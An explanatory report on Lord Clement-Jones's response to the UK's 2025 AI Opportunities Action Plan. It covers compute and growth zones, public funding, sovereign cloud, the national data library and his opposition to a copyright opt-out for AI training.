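# Lord Clement-Jones's response to the 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan

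## The plan and Clement-Jones's first reply

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is an independent report on how the United Kingdom should develop and use artificial intelligence. The government commissioned it from Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research. Ministers published it on 13 January 2025, along with a government response that stated how and by when they would act on each of its 50 recommendations. Three days later the House of Lords discussed both documents, and Lord Clement-Jones replied for the Liberal Democrats. He welcomed the plan but called it "a wish list rather than a plan at present". He put eleven questions to the minister and opposed one proposal outright, on copyright.

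Tim Clement-Jones has sat in the Lords since 1998. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page lists him as his party's Lords spokesperson on digital policy from 2017 to February 2023, and on science, innovation and technology since then. He chaired the Lords select committee on AI, which reported in 2018 according to CXOTalk's *Lord Tim Clement-Jones* profile. He also co-founded the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers, according to the author's note on Abbey's page for his book *Living with the Algorithm*.

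### What Clifford proposed

Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, commissioned the plan in July 2024, the month Labour came to power. In *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Clifford (2025) argued that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He divided his recommendations into three parts, with thirty on the foundations of an AI industry, nineteen on the adoption of AI by government and business, and only one on home-grown AI companies.

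The part on foundations begins with compute, the computing capacity (mostly specialised chips in data centres) used to train and run AI models. Clifford wanted the AI Research Resource, a publicly funded group of supercomputers for researchers, to grow at least twentyfold by 2030. He expected sovereign compute, the share that the public sector owns or allocates, to remain the smallest part of the national total. To speed up private building of AI data centres, he proposed AI growth zones, areas with better access to power and help with planning approval.

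Clement-Jones asked ministers to pick at least five high-impact data sets to release through the national data library, an existing government project meant to make public sector data available for research and AI development. He also called government data a public asset and urged care in valuing it. Parliamentarians who want the state to protect and account for that value call such data "sovereign data assets".

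On copyright, he recommended that Britain make its rules on text and data mining "at least as competitive as the EU". Text and data mining is the computer analysis of large bodies of material, and a text and data mining exception permits copying works for that purpose, including AI training, without a licence. Ministers had already opened a consultation on 17 December 2024 that proposed an exception similar to the European Union's (Heywood, 2025, *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities*). Under the EU's opt-out model, developers may use a work unless the rights holder has expressly reserved it.

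To increase AI adoption, Clifford recommended an approach he called "scan, pilot, scale". Officials would monitor for useful AI tools, test them on a small scale, and then use central funding to spread the successful ones across government. He also wanted faster procurement to support this approach, and AI "champions" in industries such as life sciences and finance.

The last recommendation, number 50, was to create a government unit, UK Sovereign AI, to partner with companies and maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI (the most capable systems). It could invest directly, find sites for data centres, offer access to public data sets and help companies bring in staff from abroad. Clifford compared the approach to the state-led industrial policy of Japan and Singapore in the 1960s. In UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), Kyle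 preferred the example of the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines.

### How much of it ministers accepted

In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), ministers wrote "Agree" against 47 of the 50 recommendations and "Partially agree" against two: number 13, on a copyright-cleared set of British media for AI training, and number 21, on using the immigration system to attract AI graduates. They gave no verdict on number 24, on text and data mining, and wrote only that they had launched a consultation. The government's press release, which the UK Atomic Energy Authority carried as *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI*, nevertheless described Keir Starmer as "agreeing to take forward all 50 recommendations".

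Summaries of the government's response differ on how many recommendations it accepted. The law firm Wiggin, in *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, counted 47 agreements and three other answers. Another firm, Burges Salmon, in *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and Government Response published*, counted 48 agreed and two partially agreed, which is correct only if the consultation on recommendation 24 counts as agreement. The difference matters here because Clement-Jones opposed that recommendation. When he spoke, ministers had stated a preference on copyright but had not formally accepted Clifford's proposal.

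Ministers also used "agree" for promises that varied widely in firmness. They promised to deliver a first growth zone at Culham in Oxfordshire, subject to a deal with a private partner, and to publish a compute strategy in spring 2025. But their response to all six recommendations on the national data library was that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would "explore how" to take them forward. They answered Clifford's advice to "procure smartly" by saying that the department "will procure smartly".

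### The speech of 16 January

Clement-Jones was replying to a ministerial statement that Kyle had made in the Commons on the Monday and the Lords dealt with on the Thursday. On these occasions the opposition parties' spokespeople each speak for a few minutes, the minister immediately answers them together, and backbenchers then ask questions. There is no vote. The transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025), a site that republishes the official record, shows that the Conservative speech, Clement-Jones's speech and the minister's reply took 21 minutes in total. This format explains why he phrased so much of his speech as questions. Such questions may signal doubt, or only a wish to get an answer on the record.

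| Subject, in the order he raised it | His position | His point |
|---|---|---|
| The plan as a whole | Welcomed | It has "great potential" but is still a wish list |
| Language on regulation | Welcomed | It treats regulation as a help to innovation |
| Responsible AI | Questioned | How will ministers deal with risks beyond safety, when much British development will be open-source? |
| Automated decision-making | Questioned, critically | Why are ministers weakening citizens' rights? |
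| Public sector data | Welcomed and questioned | Britain should get the economic benefit, but what will the national data library look like? |
| Cloud storage | Questioned | What about sovereign cloud capability, alongside sovereign compute? |
| Skills | Welcomed and questioned | Training must reach beyond high-level skills |
| Data centres | Questioned | Will they have their own renewable energy, and who decides where they go? |
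| Public money | Questioned | Where will it come from, and over what period? |
| Alan Turing Institute (the national AI research institute) | Welcomed and questioned | Its role is clear, its funding is not |
| Copyright | Opposed | His party will fight any new exception that relies on an opt-out |

By this count he welcomed five things and opposed one. His tone was also friendly. He said he welcomed the plan "with rather less baggage than the Conservative Benches", and he teased ministers for invoking Babbage, Turing, the age of steam and the white heat of technology before acknowledging that the plan contained important proposals.

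He did not explain the "wish list" remark, but his later comments on money suggest what he meant. He said the plan "cannot be game-changing without public investment" and that success would depend on delivery. The documents give him considerable support. Ministers put no sum of public money against any of the 50 recommendations, and Heywood, reading the same papers for a law firm's clients, concluded that much of the detail would not come until spring or later in the year. However, ministers had set a date for every recommendation and usually named a responsible department. Lord Vallance, the science minister, emphasised those "very tight timelines" in his reply. The remark was therefore fair on resources but somewhat harsh on timing.

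A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) reported that ministers had met their commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. This is the government's own assessment, and some of the commitments were only to explore an idea or publish an update, so the figure is a weak guide to how much of Clifford's programme has been put in place.

Clement-Jones's praise for "a change of tone" on regulation has a basis in the plan. Clifford wrote that well-designed regulation, with good assurance tools, "can fuel fast, wide and safe development and adoption of AI", and that clear rules give businesses the confidence to invest. Clement-Jones picked out the part of the argument he agreed with. In the same pages, Clifford called Britain's existing "pro-innovation approach" a strength to preserve, and suggested that if regulators proved too timid, ministers might consider a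 central body able to license AI pilots that override sector rules.

One of Clement-Jones's sharpest questions was about a separate measure, the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was then before the Lords and became law later in 2025. He raised it because ministers wanted more AI in public services while, in his view, the bill reduced people's protection against automated decision-making, in which software makes decisions about people without meaningful human involvement. He also referred to a "new sovereign data office". Clifford proposed no such body, and Clement-Jones probably meant UK Sovereign AI.

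On copyright, he stated his objections instead of asking questions. He called it "the major negative in the plan for many of us", said ministers had "stacked the cards" in their consultation, and promised that his party and the creative industries would fight "tooth and nail". Baroness Stowell, a Conservative speaking for the Lords communications committee and the first backbencher to speak, also welcomed everything except the copyright recommendation.

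### Lord Markham's reply

Lord Markham, a former health minister, had spoken for the Conservatives just before Clement-Jones. He also welcomed the plan, and claimed some credit for it because a Conservative colleague had begun the work in government. His main complaint was that the government was moving too slowly. Ministers had said new university training in AI would start in autumn 2027, and he said the field would have moved on by then. They were only starting the business case for a new supercomputer, which he expected to take at least a year and a half. He also asked when the promised AI bill would appear.

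Ministers planned an AI Energy Council to bring energy and technology companies together to advise on AI's power needs. Markham called it a "quango", the dismissive British term for a public body at arm's length from ministers, and asked what it could do that the grid operator or the state energy company could not. Clement-Jones did not object to the council, but asked whether it would be responsible for securing renewable power for data centres.

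Their underlying disagreement was about the role of the state. Markham said government should lay the foundations and let businesses lead the work. Clement-Jones said private investment alone would not be enough, and asked for more public money and stronger protection for citizens. Markham did not mention copyright. He spent much of his time on NHS data and the uses of AI in hospitals, which Clement-Jones did not discuss.

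### Skills and digital inclusion

Both men raised training. Markham worried that specialists would arrive too late, while Clement-Jones was concerned that ministers were focusing too much on specialists. He said a policy for high-level skills was not enough because AI "is also shaping workplaces, services and lives". He asked whether the Digital Inclusion Action Committee, a group led by Baroness Armstrong that advises on helping people who lack the skills or means to get online, would have a role. He also asked whether changes to skills boot camps, short government-funded courses for adults, were part of the effort.

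The plan supports his reading. Clifford devoted nine recommendations to skills under a heading about "the next generation of AI scientists and founders". He wanted tens of thousands more AI professionals by 2030, a scholarship scheme with a first intake of 100, more research fellowships and a government headhunting team. He noted that only 22% of people working in AI and data science are women, and proposed apprenticeships and other non-university routes into the profession. Only one of the nine, on lifelong learning, deals with workers in general, and none of the plan's 50 recommendations is about digital inclusion.

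Vallance agreed that training was "crucial" and could not wait until 2027. He said that Skills England, the government's skills agency, would soon report on the first phase of its work, and would report again in the autumn. He also said that the earliest training recommendations would have results to report that spring. This addressed Markham's point about dates. He did not address Clement-Jones's two specific questions, about Baroness Armstrong's committee and the boot camps.

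Policy has since moved some way towards the broader approach. In a later Lords exchange, recorded on Parallel Parliament's *Technology Adoption Review* page, a minister cited a plan to train 7.5 million workers in essential AI skills by 2030. By January 2026 the target had risen to 10 million, and ministers reported that they and their industry partners had delivered more than a million free courses. That figure doesn't show how many people finished a course or what they can now do, and free online lessons are of limited use to people without internet access. There is also no evidence that Clement-Jones's intervention prompted the change. Ministers have supported specialists too, committing £187 million to TechFirst, a technology skills programme, and launching AI master's scholarships at nine universities. In the later Lords exchange, Clement-Jones pressed the case for top researchers, citing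 a warning that high visa fees were keeping early-career scientists away. Ministers have since promised to reimburse visa fees for some researchers in fields such as AI.

Responsibility for all this moved in July 2026, when Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, abolished DSIT. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, judged AI policy the most fragmented part of the new arrangement. Digital inclusion and skills went to the enlarged culture department, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. Overall AI strategy went to a taskforce at the centre of government. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced Lord Vallance as its chair.

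## Computing power, AI growth zones and who pays

Clifford proposed a public programme of computing for researchers and a much larger private programme of data centres. For the public programme, the UK government promised to begin the twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource with a new supercomputer that would at least double the resource's capacity, and to choose a site and suppliers during 2025.

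The private side started with a growth zone at Culham, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Ministers wanted a company to build a 100-megawatt data centre there, expand it later to 500 megawatts, and reserve some computing power for the public sector. Britain's data centres have a total capacity of about 2 gigawatts, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), so the finished site would equal about a quarter of the current total.

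Clement-Jones did not object to any of this. His questions were about money, power and cloud storage.

### What the compute targets amount to

Lord Vallance responded to the complaints about slow progress by pointing to two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, which would open to users that spring. He said they would raise public AI compute "something like thirtyfold, instantly", and that the plan "beyond that" was a twentyfold increase by 2030.

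The thirtyfold rise is measured from the capacity that existed before Dawn and Isambard-AI, while the twentyfold rise is measured from the AI Research Resource, which the government described as already including both machines. A twentyfold target measured from the older base would make no sense, because the two machines alone would have exceeded it. The multiples therefore compound to 600 times the capacity that existed before the two machines.

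| Stage | Public AI compute (level before Dawn and Isambard-AI = 1) |
|---|---|
| Before the two machines | 1 |
| Both machines fully running, 2025 | about 30 |
| With the promised new supercomputer | at least 60 |
| Target for 2030 | about 600 |

Dawn and Isambard-AI were close to opening when Clifford reported, so the thirtyfold rise was not a result of his plan. The second promise, to increase capacity twentyfold in five years, is harder to keep because capacity has to double about every 14 months. The new supercomputer would supply only the first doubling, and capacity would still have to grow tenfold after that.

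A year after the plan, ministers told the UK Parliament that Isambard-AI was running and that they had committed to a sixfold increase in supercomputer capacity at Cambridge by spring 2026. The sixfold figure applies only to Cambridge, so it does not measure progress towards the twentyfold national target.

### Public money and the spending review

Clement-Jones argued that the plan "cannot all be done with private sector investment". He asked where the public money would come from and over what period. He also asked how a ten-year plan for compute could fit with a spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for a few years at a time.

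The wording of the documents supports his concern. Clifford had asked for a long-term infrastructure plan "backed by a 10-year investment commitment". Ministers wrote "Agree" and promised a ten-year roadmap, which states intentions but commits nobody to spending. Vallance did not answer the question about timescale. Parallel Parliament records him as saying that the programme was "fully funded" but that a spending review would follow, as it does under every government. He most likely meant that ministers had money for work already under way and would have to bargain for the rest.

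Clement-Jones also asked about support for spin-out companies and about the Compound Semiconductor Applications Catapult, a publicly backed centre that helps companies use specialised chip materials. Vallance did not address either. He said exascale computing, which uses very large machines for science in general, was separate from AI compute and still under consideration.

In June 2026, 17 months after Clement-Jones asked about chips, the government put a larger sum, £1.1 billion, into the chip industry, and Starmer announced a sovereign compute strategy for British start-ups, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026).

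Private commitments came faster. In his January 2025 statement, Kyle cited £25 billion of AI investment since the election and another £14 billion that week. By May 2026 companies had committed more than £28 billion to the growth zones alone, according to a minister's written answer on Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026) page. Some of the promised projects may never be built. Even so, the commitments suggest that Clement-Jones's argument is weaker for commercial data centres than for public research machines, because investors have much less reason to give university researchers free computing time than to pay for commercial sites.

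### Who decides where data centres go

Clement-Jones asked how ministers would choose locations for data centres and growth zones. Vallance did not answer him directly, but in the same debate he told Viscount Stansgate, a Labour peer, that the centres would go where renewable or other power was easy to obtain, and that Culham came first because it already had a large supply. When Lord Wallace, a Liberal Democrat, asked Vallance not to put everything in the south and east of England again, Vallance assured him that the zones would not be concentrated there.

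Clement-Jones returned to the subject on 28 January 2025, during a debate on the data bill. Hansard's *Creative Industries* (2025) records that he was reassured to hear that the national energy system operator might include data centres in its long-term plans for where power and grid lines should go. He said it was "less clear" how the government would decide where to put the data centres themselves, and he asked the minister to explain. His few recorded remarks on growth zones are mostly questions like this one, and he has not used them to propose his own siting policy.

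The process turned out to be a competition. Ministers invited bids in February 2025, and Vallance said that July that more than 50 had come in. They have since named five zones:

- Culham in Oxfordshire
- the North East of England
- Anglesey in North Wales
- a cluster in South Wales, from Newport to Bridgend
- Lanarkshire in Scotland

Four of the five are outside the south and east of England, so Vallance has kept his promise to Wallace.

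Local councils normally decide planning applications, and the choice of an AI growth zone does not settle who approves each building there. Under rules that the Lords examined in November 2025, the developer of a large data centre may ask to use the national process instead, and the Secretary of State decides the application if the project is nationally significant. In Hansard's *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations* (2025), Baroness Pinnock supported this in principle for the Liberal Democrats. She objected that ministers were also dropping the legal duty to consult local people before an application, and asked when they would publish the policy statement that would guide decisions. Ministers have since published a draft. Councils in England must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres.

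The answer to Clement-Jones's question is that developers propose sites, ministers pick the zones, and either a council or a minister grants permission. The developer has some say in which of the two decides.

### Power and water

He also asked whether ministers would task the AI Energy Council with ensuring that new data centres had "their own renewable energy sources". He did not give his reasons, but the scale of demand explains the question. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reports that a 90-megawatt data centre running continuously uses as much electricity as about 315,000 typical homes. On the same basis, Culham at 500 megawatts would use as much as 1.75 million homes. Unless such sites add new clean power, they compete for the existing supply with everyone else trying to stop burning gas.

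Ministers have not imposed the requirement Clement-Jones suggested. He wanted the council to settle the matter, but in July 2025 Vallance said that one of its working groups was considering whether and where data centres should adopt renewable and low-carbon power (Hansard, *Data Centres*, 2025).

Policy has since moved further from his suggestion. In October 2026 ministers published a voluntary Data Centre Covenant, which offers faster grid connections to "strategic" projects that meet environmental and community tests. Clark and colleagues explain that projects in a higher category, "exceptionally strategic", may generate power on site, including with gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. A data centre could then have its own energy source, as he wanted, but one that runs on fossil fuel. Data centres in the Anglesey zone could instead use nuclear power, which is low-carbon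 but not renewable. An energy minister said in Hansard's *Data Centres* (2026) that they could draw directly on a new small nuclear reactor at Wylfa, for which the contract had just been signed.

Others later raised the issue of water. In July 2025 the Bishop of Oxford complained that there was no formal record of how much water data centres used, and no public criteria for judging a proposal such as Culham. Vallance replied that bidders for growth zones had to state how much water they needed and have the water company confirm that it could supply it. The rules are looser for data centres elsewhere. When Pinnock asked that November whether all new sites would have to recirculate their water, the minister said the practice was becoming more common and encouraged developers to talk to suppliers early.

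### What has been built

The government made its main attempt to speed up construction in November 2025. UK Parliament's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) sets out a package that gave the zones priority for grid connections, changed planning rules in England and created a single office to deal with investors. The package also offered local communities an initial £5 million per site. That is £25 million across five zones, less than 0.1% of the money companies have committed.

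The larger public contribution may come through electricity prices. Wind farms in the north sometimes produce more power than the grid can carry south, and managing the surplus adds to the system's costs. Nearby data centres can use that power, and ministers proposed to pass some of the saving on to them as a discount. *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, lists Scotland, Cumbria and the North East as the areas that would benefit. The discount matters because powering a data centre in Britain costs four times as much as in the United States, according to the Social Market Foundation, a think tank that Clark and colleagues cite.

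Progress on the AI growth zones is uneven. Lanarkshire secured a £300 million investment in August 2026, when the computer company Dell set up a Scottish base there, according to Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). Culham, which was supposed to be the first zone, is behind. Oxford Clarion's *Oxfordshire welcomes its new AI overlords* (2026) still listed it among Oxfordshire's proposed data centres on 30 November 2026, more than 22 months after ministers announced it.

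Limited grid capacity is the main shortage holding projects back. Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords in April 2026 that proposed data centres were seeking 50 gigawatts, more than Britain's current peak demand. Some of those proposals are speculative, and ministers have promised to clear them from the queue, but real projects can also wait for years. Euronews reported that the planned site of Britain's biggest AI supercomputer might not get enough power until the 2030s, and its developer hopes to reach only 90 megawatts, less than Culham's first stage. The Lords Science and Technology Committee has opened an inquiry into whether government policy can support the expansion, according to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026). Clement-Jones's emphasis on public money was reasonable, but his questions about energy have proved more important for the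 growth zones.

### UK Sovereign AI

Ministers had promised details of UK Sovereign AI by spring 2025. On 5 June, Clement-Jones pointed out that "spring is over" and asked whether the unit would be able to invest directly in companies, set up joint ventures and make advance market commitments (promises to buy a product if a company succeeds in making it), as Clifford had recommended. He also asked how it would secure economic benefit and influence over AI governance for Britain. In Hansard (2025), Vallance called these questions "the right ones" to raise, conceded that the details would not come in spring, and said more would follow the spending review.

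The unit now runs a £500 million fund. According to the UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* page, young companies can get equity investment of up to £10 million, fast visas for staff, awards and contracts of up to £10 million, and up to a million hours on the specialised chips in public supercomputers. A million hours equals about 114 chips running nonstop for a year, which is useful to a start-up but far from enough to train a leading model.

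The unit did get the power to invest, and it has used it. In November 2026 it backed Fractile, which designs AI chips, and Agon, which makes autonomous defence systems, according to Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) and Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026). On advance purchases, a minister said in June 2026 that work to make the government an early customer of such companies was still "ongoing". Joint ventures are not among the fund's main offers. The closest it comes to a governance role is a priority area for companies that test and monitor AI systems.

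The £500 million fund is much smaller than some in the industry want. *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI* (Woollacott, 2026) reports an open letter from technology executives asking for 40 times as much. They have an obvious interest in a bigger fund. Still, £500 million would fund only 50 companies at £10 million each, and Lord Ranger, a Conservative, told the Lords that Britain tends to lose its firms to foreign investors later, when they need to grow.

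### Sovereign compute without sovereign cloud

The plan's "sovereign compute" consists of machines for AI research and development, but government records and everyday services mostly depend on storage and processing that departments rent from cloud companies. Clement-Jones asked why ministers wanted control of the research machines but not of the cloud services, and said that the police "cannot even find a supplier" that guarantees to keep their records in the UK. Of his questions, this one has had the least satisfactory answer, because Vallance did not address it.

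He gave no source for the remark about the police. The likely background is Computer Weekly's 2024 report *Microsoft admits no guarantee of sovereignty for UK policing data*. It describes letters in which Microsoft told Scottish policing bodies that it could not guarantee that material in their digital evidence system would stay in the UK. The letters show a serious weakness in Microsoft's service but leave open whether other suppliers could do better. British cloud companies say that some of them can.

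Lord Clement-Jones has raised the issue of cloud providers more persistently than any other in this part of the plan. After an Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025, which he called a "wake-up call", he asked whether government purchasing would change to favour British providers. Citing the Competition and Markets Authority, he said that two American companies held 70% to 90% of the market. In Hansard's *Amazon Web Services Debate* (2025), the minister, Lord Leong, put the share of three companies at about 60%. The two figures cannot both describe the same market, and neither man said which market he meant. Leong promised no change in purchasing and said the decisions were up to departments.

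Spending data support the general point about dependence. Computer Weekly's *Breaking the stranglehold* found that 95% of more than 1,100 public bodies spent money with the big American cloud providers in 2023/24. Thirteen of 22 government departments spent at least half of their technology budget with them. DSIT told the magazine in February 2026 that it had no settled definition of digital sovereignty. Clement-Jones suggested that this suited ministers, who "don't have to regulate" what they have not defined.

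On 1 June 2026 Clement-Jones asked how the Sovereign AI Fund would reduce public sector dependence on foreign cloud providers. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, said the fund was "not designed to replace foreign cloud providers" or to make Britain self-sufficient (Hansard, 2026). She said it aimed to reduce strategic dependence by backing companies in areas where Britain could compete. He then asked when ministers would reform G-Cloud, the catalogue through which public bodies buy cloud services, and whether "sovereign AI" would remain a slogan without that reform. Lloyd gave no date, but said that public bodies do not choose or exclude suppliers purely by nationality and that contracts must offer security and value for money.

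Her answer reflects a difference in policy between ministers and Clement-Jones. He wants the state to use its buying power to build up a British alternative, which might cost more at first and would take years to match the American services. Ministers want access to the best services available and a British stake in selected technologies. In a July 2026 briefing, the Lords Library described the government's approach in similar terms and noted that Britain had no explicit strategy for digital sovereignty.

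## Access to public data and to creative work

Clifford wanted AI developers to have easier access to data held by public bodies, such as health records, and to creative work, such as books, journalism and music, which mostly belongs to private owners. Clement-Jones welcomed the first idea, with conditions, and opposed the second. Both positions fit the principle that the owner of the material should set the terms for its use and share in what it earns. Ministers can do that for public data because they hold it on the public's behalf. On copyright, they were proposing to let developers use other people's property unless the owners objected.

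### Public data and the national data library

Recommendations 7 to 13 of the plan concern data. Clifford asked for at least five high-impact data sets and described government data as "a public asset". The UK government's text of the plan shows that he also wanted officials to collect new data in areas of British strength, and to offer start-ups access to proprietary data along with computing time. He reasoned that data is especially valuable to developers when current models have not trained on it. For highly sensitive records he suggested synthetic data, which imitates the statistical patterns of real records so that researchers do not need the originals.

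On 16 January Clement-Jones welcomed the aim of an economic return for Britain. He asked what the National Data Library would be and whether it would need legislation. The documents contained neither answer. In its response to Clifford's plan, the UK government promised "strong privacy-preserving safeguards" and further details by summer 2025.

According to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Clement-Jones debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2025), Clement-Jones used a debate on the data bill on 28 January to urge ministers to balance the benefits of sharing data with individual rights and public trust, and to get proper value for public digital assets. These aims can conflict. The detailed health records that are most useful to researchers also reveal the most about patients. A high licence fee would earn the NHS more money but might shut out the small British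 firms that Clifford hoped to help. Clement-Jones did not say how he would settle such conflicts, but he called the matter a "here-and-now issue" and mentioned the NHS's contract with Palantir, an American data company.

### The case for sovereign data assets

The debate was about Amendments 58 and 71, presented by Baroness Kidron, a crossbench (non-party) peer and former film director. The amendments would have created a legal category of sovereign data assets and set statutory rules for overseeing the national data library. Ministers would have had to report the assets' value and expected earnings. The amendments would also have set rules on consent and created a public licensing system that favoured British organisations.

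Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer who signed Amendment 58, approached the subject as an accountant. He said people often called data "the new oil", but he had never seen a company value data in its accounts. In Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*, he presented the sovereign label as a way to bring accounting discipline to public data. He argued that the state should protect the data, value it regularly and account for any returns. He also linked the subject to trust, noting how many people had opted out of NHS data collection.

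Lord Freyberg, another crossbencher, argued that the National Audit Office monitors the country's physical infrastructure while nobody properly accounts for what taxpayers have spent on data. He cited a 2019 analysis by the accountancy firm Ernst & Young, which projected that a curated NHS data set could generate £5 billion a year for Britain and £4.6 billion in benefits to patients. The NHS would first have to prepare that data set, so the estimate is a poor guide to what the records would fetch today. His stronger point was that Britain had no reliable way to check whether such gains appeared or who received them. He feared that companies paying tax overseas would take the data cheaply and sell it back as expensive treatments.

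Lord Tarassenko wanted the law to strengthen the NHS's bargaining position. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that usable NHS data sets already existed, that AI companies were keen to access them, and that firms headquartered in Britain should get preferential terms.

Viscount Camrose, replying for the Conservatives, agreed that the policy mattered but said it would not be "appropriate to legislate at this stage", because ministers were still working out what they wanted. He asked for a timetable and a clear explanation of how the library would work and of its risks, costs and benefits, since he thought uncertainty was causing much of the public's concern.

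Camrose was right that Parliament would have been regulating a library that nobody had yet designed. But waiting risked letting public bodies sign contracts before there were any rules. Kidron later raised this risk when she asked Lord Vallance to assure the House that valuable public data sets would not go to international technology companies before Parliament understood the terms (Parallel Parliament, *Baroness Kidron debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*). Vallance responded by describing the new sovereign AI unit, which would look at data as well as hardware and software.

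### What the library became

Ministers launched the national data library in June 2026, with a first project on early childhood, as Wray reported in *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project*. The library is a rebuilt version of data.gov.uk, the government's open data website, which dates from 2010. Lanman and Panayotova (2026), in *The National Data Library*, explain that the site links to data on other public bodies' sites and does not hold the data itself. Their team's first priority was to repair the site, and they removed 60,818 broken links and fixed others, which cut the share of broken links from over 30% to about 7%.

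In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many data sets the library had made available to accredited researchers and to commercial developers, and how long they typically waited for access. Stephanie Peacock, a minister in the culture department, which now runs the library, answered in UK Parliament's *Research* (2026). She said the library listed more than 46,000 data sets and had more than 80 new pages grouping data by topic. She gave no waiting time, because most of the data is open to anyone immediately. When a data set needs a licence, the library directs the user to the body that publishes it.

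This service is useful but much smaller than Clifford had in mind. Most of what it lists was already public, so AI companies could have trained on it before the launch. Foreign companies can use open data on the same terms as British ones, so Britain gets no special return from it. Each publisher still decides on any licence fee, without the common approach to value that Stevenson and Freyberg wanted.

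The library's modest design also avoids most of the risks that worried Clement-Jones, because a directory of open data exposes few private records. A website that links to published data doesn't seem to need new legal powers either, so his question about legislation has become less urgent. It would matter again if ministers used the library to share confidential records. An expert group that advised on the library's design finished its work in September 2026, according to the UK government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026).

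### Data communities

Clement-Jones also wanted people to have more say over their personal data. On 21 January 2025 he supported Kidron's proposals for data communities, groups whose members assign rights over their data to a third party that acts for all of them. Patients, for example, could appoint a body to negotiate with a company that wanted to study their records.

Kidron proposed this partly as a criticism of Clifford. In Parallel Parliament's *Lord Clement-Jones debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, she says that his plan repeatedly recommends easier access to data for organisations but does not mention how citizens could pool their data and use it together. She also complains of a "relentless tech sector viewpoint" and points out that Clifford invests in AI companies.

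Clement-Jones co-signed two of the amendments, 42 and 43 (UK Parliament, *Second Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2025). Amendment 42 would have required the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, to write a code of practice. Community members could have chosen which data and rights to assign, for what purpose and for how long. Amendment 43 would have created a public register and two complaints procedures, one for members' complaints about their community and one for communities' complaints about organisations that held their members' data.

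He argued that communities would give people more bargaining power and spare them from dealing with complicated data law alone. He added that the idea had a long history, starting with the Hall-Pesenti review, an earlier study of the British AI industry for the government.

Camrose called data communities a powerful idea but asked "what prevents this being done already?" He said he could already process his neighbours' data lawfully if he wanted to organise them against a local development. He also thought a code, a register and complaints procedures would be burdensome.

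His example shows that people can pool information they already have. It shows less about how a group can get data from a company that is slow to hand it over. Amendments 42 and 43 would have helped most there, by providing guidance for data holders and a route for complaints. Clement-Jones had already said that he and Kidron wanted "positive steps", not just an assurance that nothing stood in the way. Lord Leong, for the government, offered a meeting with officials and agreed to widen the invitation when Clement-Jones asked.

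### Recommendation 24 and the opt-out

In a short case for changing copyright law, Clifford wrote that uncertainty about intellectual property was holding back both AI and the creative industries. He said Britain was falling behind the EU, which had found a way to support AI while leaving rights holders in control of their work. His recommendation 13 took a different approach, in which the country would license copyright-cleared British media to developers around the world. Under an opt-out, archives that were not online would keep their value, but developers would have less reason to pay for anything they could freely copy from the web.

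Ministers had three aims in their consultation. They wanted rights holders to control their work and be paid for it, developers to have access to good material, and both sides to have more transparency. They offered four options:

- leave the law as it was
- strengthen copyright so that AI training always required a licence
- allow a broad text and data mining exception
- allow an exception with an opt-out and transparency measures

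They preferred the last option, but said they would go ahead with it only if the arrangements for transparency and for reserving rights were "effective, accessible, and widely adopted".

Developers argue that negotiating over each of the billions of items used to train the most capable models would be slow and expensive. They also argue that if Britain's rules are stricter than other countries', companies can train their models elsewhere, in which case British creators might receive no payment and Britain would lose the investment. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the United States, the EU and Japan as places where training on publicly available works without a licence is lawful under certain conditions, or where developers argue that it is.

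### Clement-Jones's argument of 30 January

Clement-Jones gave his fullest answer in a debate on 30 January 2025 that Lord Foster, a fellow Liberal Democrat, had secured. He began by arguing that the consultation rested on a "false premise of legal uncertainty", because commercial developers already needed a licence for the material they trained on. Two days earlier he had called unlicensed use "theft on a mass scale".

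He then argued that licensing worked. OpenAI had signed deals with News Corp, Axel Springer, the Atlantic and Reuters, and Britain had well-established collecting societies, which license works for many creators at once and share out the money. He concluded that there was "no excuse of market failure".

His third argument was that ministers were proposing to rely on technology that did not exist. An opt-out needs a reliable way for owners to reserve their rights and for developers to recognise that they have done so, and he said that no effective system was in use anywhere in the world.

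He asked how owners could "opt out of something they do not know about". Developers could copy websites without identifying themselves, or collect material for one purpose and then use it to train AI. Objecting after training would be too late, because developers could not delete the work from the finished model. He wanted companies to identify their crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically), disclose what each was for, and use separate crawlers for separate purposes. He ended by asking the minister to withdraw the opt-out as the preferred option, which he said would have creative people "dancing in the streets".

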